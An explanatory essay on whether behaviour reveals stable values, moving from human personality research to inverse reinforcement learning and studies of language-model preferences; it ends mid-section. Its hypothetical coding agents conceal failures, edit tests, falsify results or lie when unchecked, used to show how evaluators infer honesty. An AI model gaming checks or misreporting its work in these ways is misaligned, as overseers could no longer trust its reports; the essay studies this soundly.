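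Early trait psychologists expected a conscientious person to be more conscientious than others in every situation. Researchers tested this by comparing how individuals ranked in one situation with how they ranked in another. They measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 if behaviour in one situation perfectly predicts behaviour in the other and 0 if it doesn't help predict it. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did this in the 1920s with schoolchildren, whom they gave opportunities to cheat. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) describes a 1929 study by Theodore Newcomb of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation was about 0.14, so a boy's behaviour in one situation accounted for only about 2% (0.14 squared) of the differences between boys in another.

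Walter Mischel reviewed decades of such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and observed that correlations between measures of a trait and behaviour seldom exceeded about 0.30. Many psychologists took the book as an attack on the idea of personality, and a 2025 paper, *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*, still describes it as dismissing the possibility of stable traits. Mischel himself said that researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong place.

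Seymour Epstein replied that a single observation is a poor measure of anyone, and that averages over many observations are stable. A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, the averages over two separate sets of k comparable situations correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With Newcomb's r of 0.14 and k = 21, the formula gives 2.94 / 3.8, or about 0.77. So a researcher who watched a boy at one game could predict almost nothing about how he would act at dinner, but by averaging 21 such observations could predict fairly well how outgoing he would be over the rest of the summer.

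Observations of daily life support Epstein. Ed Diener and Randy Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984), collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were seldom highly consistent across situations, but people's average levels tended to be stable and consistent. Epstein saw no conflict between broad traits and powerful situations, since a trait could determine a person's average behavior while situations determined what the person did on each occasion.

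An average is less useful for predicting a particular case. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare it to climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages could not forecast or explain tomorrow's weather. Similarly, if an evaluator reports that an agent falsifies 3% of its results, a customer whose product resembles the few situations in which it does so still needs to know how the agent is likely to behave in that product.

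### If-then profiles

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for consistent patterns in how a person's behaviour varies from one situation to another. They ran their study at a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child responded in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or sent them out of an activity.

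The researchers compared each child's behaviour in a situation with what was normal there. Nearly all children may be more aggressive when teased than when praised, and this comparison removes that shared effect, leaving each child's individual pattern. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but slightly less so when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child was friendly, and about average when an adult warned him.

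The team then computed each child's pattern twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two patterns. If the variation were only noise, the average correlation would be close to zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly and helpful talk. All four were statistically significant, though the lowest leaves most of the variation unexplained. The children at this camp may have had more pronounced patterns of aggression than most children.

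A study of 63 college students suggests that people partly recognise such patterns in themselves. Students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than their peers. But their own profiles were stable, with a correlation close to 0.5, while the profiles of students who saw themselves as variable were hardly stable.

Behaviour that changes with the environment can come from something in the agent that does not change. Mischel gives the example of two people with the same average level of aggression. One bullies people he has power over and is charming to those with power over him, and the other does the opposite. Anyone who watched each of them in only one situation would misjudge both. The pattern of each person's behaviour across situations shows a difference that the average hides, and suggests what each of them wants. Similarly, a model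 that edits tests in one product and reports failures in another may be following a pattern that it would repeat in every similar pair of products.

### Traits as distributions, and doubts about character

William Fleeson combined the two sides in 2001 by treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. He had people report several times a day how they were acting, and found that a typical person moved through most of the range of a trait within a couple of weeks. An introvert is sometimes talkative, but less often than an extravert. But the centre of each person's distribution was very stable. According to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variation in states that correspond to the Big Five, the five broad traits of a standard personality model. The remaining 67% to 82% is variation within each person,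 plus any measurement error.

Fleeson's approach preserves traits, but someone who relies on a friend's honesty expects more than honesty on average. The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in 1999, and John Doris, in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, argued that the psychological evidence undermines the ordinary idea of character. Both discussed an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late. Harman suggested that character traits, as people ordinarily understand them, might not exist. Doris accepted narrow traits, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends, but doubted that many people have courage in general.

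Philosophers call this view situationism. According to Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, its critics usually either dispute the experiments or revise the concept of a trait to take account of situations. Darley and Batson themselves suggested that some of the late students were torn, because the experimenter was depending on them to arrive. A student who hurried past may still have cared about the stranger. Rachana Kamtekar objects more generally that situationists treat a virtue as a habit of producing one type of behaviour. In the older tradition, a virtue is a way of responding to reasons, which can call for different behaviour in different situations.

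Kamtekar's reply weakens the inference from varied behaviour to a lack of character, but it does not explain every experiment. An appointment is a reason to hurry, though a poor reason to leave someone in a doorway. Other studies that Shaw and colleagues cite found people more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, but neither the smell nor the noise is a reason to help or to refuse. If such effects are real and large, they count against reason-responsive character too.

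### When a profile counts as a value

If every stable profile, meaning any function from situations to actions, counted as a value, ascribing a value to an agent would predict nothing about situations in which it hasn't been tested. Suppose five yes-or-no features describe each situation a coding agent might meet, such as whether the test files are open and whether a colleague will review the work. This gives 32 kinds of situation. If the agent either reports or conceals a failure in each, there are 2³² possible profiles, about 4.3 billion. For any untested situation, the agent reports the failure in exactly half of the profiles that fit the results so far and conceals it in the other half. Even if an evaluator tries 31 of the situations and the agent reports the failure every time, two profiles still fit, one in which it reports the failure in the last situation and one in which it conceals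 it.

The ascription becomes informative when it excludes most profiles. If the agent's behaviour depends on at most one of the five features, only 12 profiles are left: always report, always conceal, and two for each feature, according to whether the agent reports only when the feature is present or only when it is absent. Four tests can tell all 12 apart if each feature is present in some tests and absent in others, and no two features always match or always differ across the tests. The results then predict what the agent will do in the other 28 situations, and the ascription has content because those predictions can fail.

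The conditions should be general as well as few, meaning that they apply in settings nobody has tried. An agent that reports failures only when the name of the test file begins with a vowel has a profile with a single condition, but nobody would call it a form of honesty. Mischel and Shoda point out that a finding about what a child at the camp does in the woodworking class is little help in predicting what the child does elsewhere. A finding about how the child responds to teasing applies more widely, because other children can tease the child almost anywhere.

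The conditions should also be facts that someone who held the value would treat as reasons. An agent that writes false sentences in a novel and true ones in a test report varies its behaviour for a reason an honest person would recognise, because readers of a novel do not expect the truth. An agent that lies only when nobody will check also follows a simple and general rule, but a person who cared about truth would not treat the absence of checks as a reason to lie. The profile is still evidence of a different value, perhaps avoiding blame. Similarly, the agent in the previous section that satisfies as many checks as possible has a stable priority on passing checks, which its observers may mistake for honesty.

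A profile also differs from whatever produces it. In Mischel and Shoda's theory, a situation activates some of a person's thoughts and feelings, which activate others and finally lead to action. The system has five kinds of components, including "goals and values", how the person interprets events, and what they expect to happen. Two people who value the same things may therefore have different profiles because they interpret a remark differently. On this theory, values are inside the person and help to explain the profile, which is only indirect evidence of them.

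Shalom Schwartz's widely used definition, which is stricter about consistency, describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work and school, with friends and strangers. For Schwartz, this generality distinguishes values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations.

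The definition does not require constant behaviour, because several values usually bear on an action and people trade them off. An agent that ranks truthful reporting above finishing the job may finish thousands of jobs before the two conflict, but the ranking should hold when they do. If the agent puts truthful reporting first in the product where it may stop, and finishing first in the product where tests must pass, it has an if-then profile but no single ranking of those two goals. It could still have a value in Schwartz's sense if it ranks obedience to instructions above both, since each product's instructions would then explain its choice. Like a profile, this explanation needs limits, because anyone who may add a new value after every surprising choice can make any behaviour look consistent.

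### From people to language models

Several recent papers apply these ideas to language models. Shaw and colleagues borrowed from the situationists to test whether morally irrelevant stories and images shift a model's moral judgements. Wei and colleagues looked for if-then patterns inside two models, each with about eight billion weights. They identified the artificial neurons (small computing units) whose activity differed when a prompt asked for opposite personalities, such as outgoing and withdrawn. Which neurons these were, and how active they were, varied with the topic of the question. Within a single trait, the largest differences between topics were about as large as the differences between traits, and questions on the same topic produced similar activity. Some of this pattern may reflect the subject matter of the questions more than personality, and the models were acting out personalities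 on instruction.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, provide evidence of more stable tendencies. They searched one model for internal features that respond to a trait in many situations. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active for 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious behaviour and for 31 of 500 descriptions of the opposite behaviour in the same situations. These numbers hardly changed when they reworded the descriptions. When they strengthened or reversed the features, the model's choices in a separate set of situations shifted towards or away from the corresponding traits. An internal tendency can therefore influence behaviour in many settings, although the experiment does not establish how strongly it does so when nobody alters the features.

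Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, study models that play survey respondents from written profiles. Their formula for human behaviour combines a stable part that contains values and habits, an identity that the context calls up (such as employee or parent), and the situation itself. They cite a study of Reddit posts in which 72% to 74% of the variation in personality measures was within the same person rather than between people. The simulated people with fixed profiles behaved almost the same in every situation, varying far less than real people do. A language model in a role can therefore be too consistent to imitate a person well.

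The comparison with people is imperfect, partly because each child at the camp was one individual, while a model may run as thousands of copies at once. The copies have identical weights but different instructions and memories. The difference between the tests-must-pass and may-stop products is variation within an individual if all the copies count as one, but variation between individuals if each product contains its own. Researchers have to decide how to count individuals before they calculate how much variation to attribute to models and how much to environments.

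People also partly choose and create their situations, as Mischel and Shoda emphasise. An honest person may turn down a job that would require lying, so her situations are evidence of her character. A model has no comparable say in which company deploys it or what its system prompt contains.

A model's profile is easier to measure than a child's because an evaluator can return the model to exactly the same starting point and repeat a situation a thousand times. The camp observers had to wait for somebody to tease a child again, and by then the child remembered the last time. But an agent without memory carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so it cannot remember having lied and resolve to do better, as a person might. A year of unchanged behaviour is also less informative about a model than about a person, because the person could have changed, while a model with fixed weights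 and fixed inputs could not. However, its developer can replace the weights overnight and keep the product's name.

Models also adopt roles on request. If a company instructs a model to play a ruthless negotiator, the model's conduct in that role is poor evidence of its values, just as an actor's performance as a murderer is poor evidence of the actor's. We can observe an actor out of role, but a model nearly always responds under some instruction or in the assistant role that its developers trained it to play. Whether training selects such a character is a question about the weights. Since we rarely see a model outside a role, the best candidates for its own values are the priorities it keeps in every role and the roles it refuses to play.

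## Why behaviour in one environment cannot settle which values produced it

To find out which priorities a model keeps in every role, an evaluator has to infer what produced its choices. Machine learning has a formal version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

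The standard model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. It is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on.

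An observer who only wanted to predict the agent in the same environment could copy its policy and ignore the reward. The reward matters when the environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a model fitted to people's past decisions can fail when a government changes the rules, because people adapt their decisions to the rules they live under. An evaluator who tests a language model in one product and wants to predict its behaviour in another has the same difficulty.

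### Many rewards for one behaviour

A reward function that assigns zero to every action in every state fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Many less trivial reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour as well. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a reward function, but nothing guarantees that it is the agent's actual one.

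Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, makes no difference to which policy is best. Other changes are harder to dismiss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, considered adding an extra amount to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole run, the extra amounts add up to

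γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that an agent's reward can change without changing its best policy. The paper adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ is the discount factor. When the discounted rewards are summed over time, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy stays the same. The paper also proves that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward keeps the best policy the same in every environment.

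Suppose a coding agent can report on its work at once or open the test log first. One agent earns nothing for opening the log and 10 points for then reporting. Another earns 4 points for opening the log and 6 for then reporting. Either would earn 3 points by reporting at once. Without discounting, both agents open the log first, because doing so earns 10 points in total rather than 3. An observer can't tell from this behaviour whether the agent values looking at the evidence for its own sake or only as a means to an accurate report.

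Whether this difference ever shows depends on what earns the 4 points. If the second agent gets them for having the log open and loses them on leaving that state, the two agents behave alike everywhere, which is the case Ng, Harada and Russell describe. If it gets them for the act of opening the log, the agents behave differently in a product where opening the log crashes the session. Assuming both know about the crash, the first agent reports at once for 3 points, and the second opens the log for 4 and never reports.

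Seeing an agent choose somewhat at random helps only partly, by showing the observer how often it takes each action as well as which one it prefers. Cao and colleagues worked out how much this leaves open. With five states and four actions, there are 20 rewards to find. The frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so the observer learns only 15 independent numbers, and five remain free. These five correspond to how good it is for the agent to be in each state, counting everything it can expect from then on. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving essentially the same result in 2002.

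Researchers who apply the method to language models face the same problem. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward by comparing a model's responses before and after training on human feedback, and acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) makes the same point, and tries to narrow the set of possible rewards by paying special attention to failures.

### A coding agent in four settings

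A small calculation shows how additional environments help. Suppose a coding agent has failed at part of its task and can either report this or keep silent. It cares about honesty to a degree h and about its user's approval to a degree a. Each setting fixes how much honesty and how much approval the agent gains by reporting instead of keeping silent. The agent reports if

h × (gain in honesty) + a × (gain in approval) > 0.

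| Setting | Gain in honesty | Gain in approval | What the agent does | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Reports | h + a > 0 |
| B | 1 | −2 | Keeps silent | h < 2a |
| C | 2 | −3 | Reports | h > 1.5a |
| D | 1 | −3 | Reports | h > 3a |

In setting A the user wants to hear about failures, so honesty and approval both favour reporting them. If the agent reports a failure, this shows only that h + a, the sum of its weights on honesty and approval, is positive. The agent might care about honesty alone (h = 1, a = 0) or approval alone (h = 0, a = 1). It could also dislike honesty and report for the sake of approval (h = −1, a = 2). An evaluator would learn nothing more about h and a by repeating the test.

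In setting B the report would annoy the user, and the agent keeps silent. Together with A, this puts h between −a and 2a, so a must be positive. The agent cares about approval, but h could still be negative. In setting C the failure is more serious and the user angrier, and the agent reports, which narrows h to between 1.5a and 2a. After three observations, the evaluator knows that the agent values a unit of honesty 1.5 to 2 times as much as a unit of approval.

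The settings help because honesty and approval change in different proportions in each. A setting where the report gained 2 of each would add nothing to what A shows. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that what an observer can learn about a reward depends on how the agent's possible courses of action differ, and that even unlimited feedback from one environment may leave part of the reward undetermined.

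The range from A, B and C predicts that the agent will keep silent in D, where h − 3a is negative. Reporting in D would require h > 3a, which contradicts h < 2a because a is positive. If the agent reports anyway, and not as a random slip, either the description leaves out a feature that matters to the agent, or h and a change with the setting.

Perhaps the report in D also prevents some harm, which is worth m points to the agent. Then h − 3a + m is positive. The evaluator can test this explanation by adding the same potential harm to setting B. The score for reporting there becomes h − 2a + m, which is even higher, so the agent should now report in B. If it keeps silent, preventing that harm doesn't explain why it reported in D.

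Alternatively, D's system prompt may stress honesty and so raise h. Someone who wants to keep h and a fixed could reply that following the prompt is a further feature with its own reward. The two accounts differ in more than wording, because they can make different predictions. Suppose h = 1.75 and a = 1. In D, a fixed bonus of 1.5 for reporting gives a score of 1.75 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.25, and raising h by 1.5 gives the same score, 3.25 − 3 = 0.25. If the stakes double, so that reporting gains 2 in honesty and loses 6 in approval, the fixed bonus gives 3.5 − 6 + 1.5 = −1 and predicts silence, while the higher h gives 6.5 − 6 = 0.5 and predicts a report.

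### When several environments are enough

Under certain conditions, behaviour in several environments determines the whole reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the observer designs the environments. One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of the routes. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, its choices show how much it values y relative to x.

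If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a short procedure recovers the reward of every state:

1. Give the agent a choice between staying in one state for good and moving to another. A knockout tournament of such choices finds the best state, and a second tournament finds the worst.
2. Let the agent choose between staying in each remaining state and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best.
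3. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is close to indifferent. This places the state on a scale from the worst to the best.

One environment can contain many of these choices at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 64 states and a permitted error of one hundredth of the scale, 19 environments are enough, with six for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles.

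The result fixes the reward only up to its scale and zero point, and doesn't rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything and happened to act this way. Amin and Singh also tried a more limited experimenter, who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. On average, even the best of many attempts to infer these rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

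Two environments can be enough if the observer knows how often the agent takes each action. Cao and colleagues consider an agent with the same reward in two environments, which differ in where actions lead or in the discount factor. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

u(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) u(s′) = w(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w(s′)

can hold for every state s and action a only when u or w is constant. Here a stands for an action, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that it leads from s to s′, and the sums run over all states s′. The left side is a change to the reward that behaviour in the first environment would never reveal, and the right side is one that behaviour in the second would never reveal. The condition therefore means that no change stays hidden in both, except adding the same number to every reward. When it holds, either one reward fits both environments, up to such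 an addition, or none does.

These conditions are hard to meet. Amin and Singh assume an agent that always acts optimally and a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues allow random choices, but they assume that the randomness follows a particular formula and that the observer knows exactly where each action leads and how often the agent takes it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with agents that are only approximately optimal. The environments differ enough to identify the reward in theory, but the inferred reward does very badly in a new environment. An evaluator of language models has only estimates from a limited number of runs, and could never list every state of a real product. However, a software environment is much easier to redesign than a maze for a mouse.

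Both results also assume that the agent pursues one fixed reward in every environment. This assumption is exactly what the two sides dispute, so the theorems alone cannot settle whether an AI system's values are in the model or in its fit with the environment. They do show how to test the assumption, because there may be no single reward that fits. With five states and four actions, the two policies have to satisfy 20 equations in 10 unknowns, which unrelated policies would almost never do. If one reward did fit a model's choices across many varied products, that would be good evidence that the model's priorities are stable.

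A misfit counts against a fixed reward only if it recurs over many runs and neither a mistake nor a difference in what the agent knew explains it. The clearest case would be a reversal. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same choice, with the same consequences, in two products that run identical weights but word their instructions differently. If the model reliably reports in one and keeps silent in the other, no single pair of h and a explains both results. A defender of the fixed reward could still write a reward function that mentions the product by name, but that function would not predict what the model does in a third product. The reversal would count against a fixed ranking, but not against a stable if-then profile.

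### Mistakes and beliefs

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward and a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and for every possible reward there is some planner that would turn it into that policy.

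The coding agent with h = 1.75 and a = 1 chooses the action with the higher score. Another agent has h = −1.75 and a = −1 and always chooses the action with the lower score. Both report in A and C and keep silent in B, and they would agree in any other setting an evaluator could devise. Which agent a developer had would matter if further training improved its planning but left its reward unchanged. The first agent would behave as before, but the second would start choosing the action with the higher score, so it would keep silent in A and C and report in B.

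Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour does not settle which values produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both makes that program hardly any longer in any reasonable programming language. Some useless explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the agent plans only one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person is longer because it has to specify many biases in detail.

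In practice, people often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Evaluators of AI systems rely on such assumptions too. If a coding agent deletes a test file, it may have wanted to hide a failure or it may have confused two file names. To infer dishonesty, the evaluator has to assume that the agent was competent enough not to confuse the names. That assumption is often reasonable, but the evaluator should report it along with the result.

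Beliefs cause a similar problem even when the agent plans perfectly and the observer knows its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how often each treatment succeeds and how success varies with patients' blood pressure. A second drug then sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Under one model of the disease, the first treatment now succeeds in 20% of patients and the second in 80%. Under another, the figures are 80% and 40%. Both models fit all the earlier data equally well. The AI will choose the treatment its own model favours, but its past behaviour doesn't reveal which model that is.

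Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities and sometimes rule out an action. But if the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour can't rule out any action. If the observer doesn't know the agent's goal either, they can predict its behaviour only by also assuming how closely that goal tracks the one they can measure. So a developer who has correctly inferred that a coding agent values honesty may still fail to predict what it does in a new product, because the agent may misunderstand what its actions do there.

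Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that most of these results assume that being evaluated doesn't change how the agent behaves.

### Separating a value from a surface feature

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the logic of settings A and B to language models. It gave models examples of a user's choices between AI products and asked them to predict the next choice. In the examples, a value always appeared with a particular surface feature. For instance, the user might always prefer a product that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance with informal language or justice with formal language.

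The examples resemble setting A because they fit a user who cares about the value, the feature or both. The test separates the value from the feature. Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the predictions followed the value 30% of the time on average (range 23% to 40%). Guessing would have scored 50%. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, as expected if every example repeats the same confound. When the models were instructed to go by the underlying value, the average rose to only 33%. When they reasoned step by step before answering, it fell to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

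Following the feature may not be a mistake, since the examples never show whether the user cared about the feature or the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always the reasonable choice. Some of their surface features also seem to matter in practice. For example, a lawyer choosing software to review contracts might care a good deal about whether it adapts to its user or behaves consistently. Human raters gave the candidate features an average of only 0.34 on a scale from −2 (deep value) to 2 (shallow preference), although the final selection favoured features rated as clearly shallow.

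People who knew which value a user preferred predicted the choice correctly in 91% of trials, so the written options did convey the values. But these participants did not have to work out the value from examples, so their score doesn't show how well people would do at the models' task. Models that received the names of the values also did well, which suggests that part of the difficulty was recognising which value was behind the choices. But if the models had only failed to recognise the value, they would have guessed and scored about 50%. Without the names they scored well below that, so the surface features must have influenced their predictions.

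The benchmark measures what the models infer about somebody else, not the models' own values. An honest model could still predict that a user will choose the formal product. Given ambiguous evidence of this kind, the models tended to explain a person's choices by surface features. Every model showed this tendency, but its strength depended on the value. When the user's preferred value was tradition, the predictions followed it 51% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for those in use at the end of 2026.

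The tendency might also affect which values a model acquires in training. Developers train models partly on people's choices between responses, and the truthful responses in that data may often also be confident or well formatted. If models generalise from training as these models did from their prompts, they could end up preferring confidence where the developers wanted honesty. The experiment gives no direct evidence of this, because the models learned from examples in the prompt and their weights never changed. To test it, a researcher could train copies of a coding agent only in settings like A, where an honest report also pleases the user, and then observe them in settings like B and C.

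## How stated preferences change with the task

The easiest way to look for a single ranking behind a language model's choices is to ask the model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and required them to answer with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

### Fitting one ranking to many choices

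A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent that follows it picks the outcome with the higher number. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues used a method with randomness built in, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927. Whenever outcome x comes up, its utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model picks the outcome with the higher draw, so it chooses x over y with probability

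P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) falls below z.

Suppose a cure for a disease, $10,000 and a kayak have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%, for choosing the cure over the money and for choosing the money over the kayak, and Φ(2), or about 98%, for choosing the cure over the kayak. If the language model picked the kayak over the cure half the time, no set of means and variances would fit all three results. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs and only 1,000 numbers to adjust, so a good fit is informative.

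The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a paper on the gap between models' utilities and their behaviour, repeated the fitting with seven newer models, and the utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

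The rankings from GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini also stayed similar across seven languages, when the questions contained typing errors or used different phrasings and labels, and when they followed long extracts from an unrelated software project. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also calculated exchange rates between goods, and found that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

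In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued lives in every country equally when its answer scale had a neutral midpoint, and ranked the countries only when the scale had no midpoint and it had to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends", and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, and they counted this as indifference by averaging over both orders of the options. But a model can also have a slight, consistent leaning that shows up only when it has to choose one option. A forced choice may measure that leaning well, but it doesn't show that the leaning would affect a decision in which the model could treat both sides equally.

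### Five writing tasks

None of these changes to the prompt gave the model a different task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task and collected over 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the neutral condition, the model just answered the question. In the others, it chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). One line at the top of the prompt named the task, and another after the two options instructed the model to reason within it. The model could write about 500 words before choosing. No prompt included an instruction to play a different person.

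In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits. Four were matters of opinion, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, had a factual basis. For each model, trait and pair of tasks, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the task affected the model's choices. They found a statistically significant effect in 37% of the 300 tests, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance.

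They then tested Llama 70B to see whether any change to the prompt would have the same effect. Rewording the prompts made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did so in 5%, which is no more than chance would produce. Changing the task did so in 37% of comparisons for this model as well.

Statistically significant differences can be small. On matters of opinion, changing the task moved a country by an average of about one place out of 15 in Llama 70B's rankings. Rewording moved countries by about a third of a place across all six traits. When Llama 70B had to answer without reasoning first, the number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, even though the largest effect of the task, a shift between richer and poorer countries, shrank by about half. Its answers had become more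 consistent, which makes small shifts easier to detect. Differences in consistency could also partly explain why Claude, the most capable of the five models, had the highest number of significant comparisons and Llama 8B the lowest.

The shift in how models rank richer and poorer countries matters because an earlier study by Francisco Kerche and colleagues, based on 20.3 million comparisons, had concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured this preference as the difference between the average ranks of southern and northern countries. On matters of opinion, Llama 70B ranked northern countries an average of 2.7 places higher in the neutral condition but only 0.7 higher in vlogs. All five models favoured northern countries more than their own average in the neutral condition and less than their average in vlogs. On the two factual traits, Llama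 70B's gap was 7.5 places in every task, the largest possible, with all seven northern countries ranked above all eight southern ones.

The second experiment used Thurstone's method on 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths averted in different regions, animals saved, more power for AI systems, and nuclear war. Each model compared every pair of outcomes in all five tasks. Across pairs of tasks, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But on average, 60.8% of a model's outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least two tasks. In school essays, for example, Claude ranked stopping an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three tasks.

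### The neutral prompt

A neutral prompt names no task but still gives the model instructions, so it doesn't show what the model prefers when nothing else influences it. In the neutral condition, the model had to compare two countries, state a preference and never call them equal. It also had to choose a tone and imagine a reader, because the prompt specified neither, and its training as an assistant presumably guided both choices.

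The results support treating the neutral prompt as one more context, and they give no reason to take the answers it produces as the model's true preferences and the others as distortions. In the neutral condition, the models wrote formally and used vocabulary very close to that of the news articles, but they hedged more than in any other condition, with words such as "perhaps" and "might". An evaluator who used only the neutral prompt would have measured Llama 70B's northern lean on matters of opinion as 2.7 places, while the average over the five tasks was 2.1. In the utility experiment, the average outcome moved 2.7 places between the neutral prompt and another task, compared with 3.0 places between Reddit and another task and about 2.3 for each of the rest.

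The neutral prompt is also unlike most use, since people ask models to write, advise or carry out a job far more often than they ask which of two states of the world the model would prefer. A company that uses a model to draft news articles would learn more from testing it on that task, even though such a test doesn't isolate what the weights contain any better than the neutral prompt does.

### How much of the ranking moved

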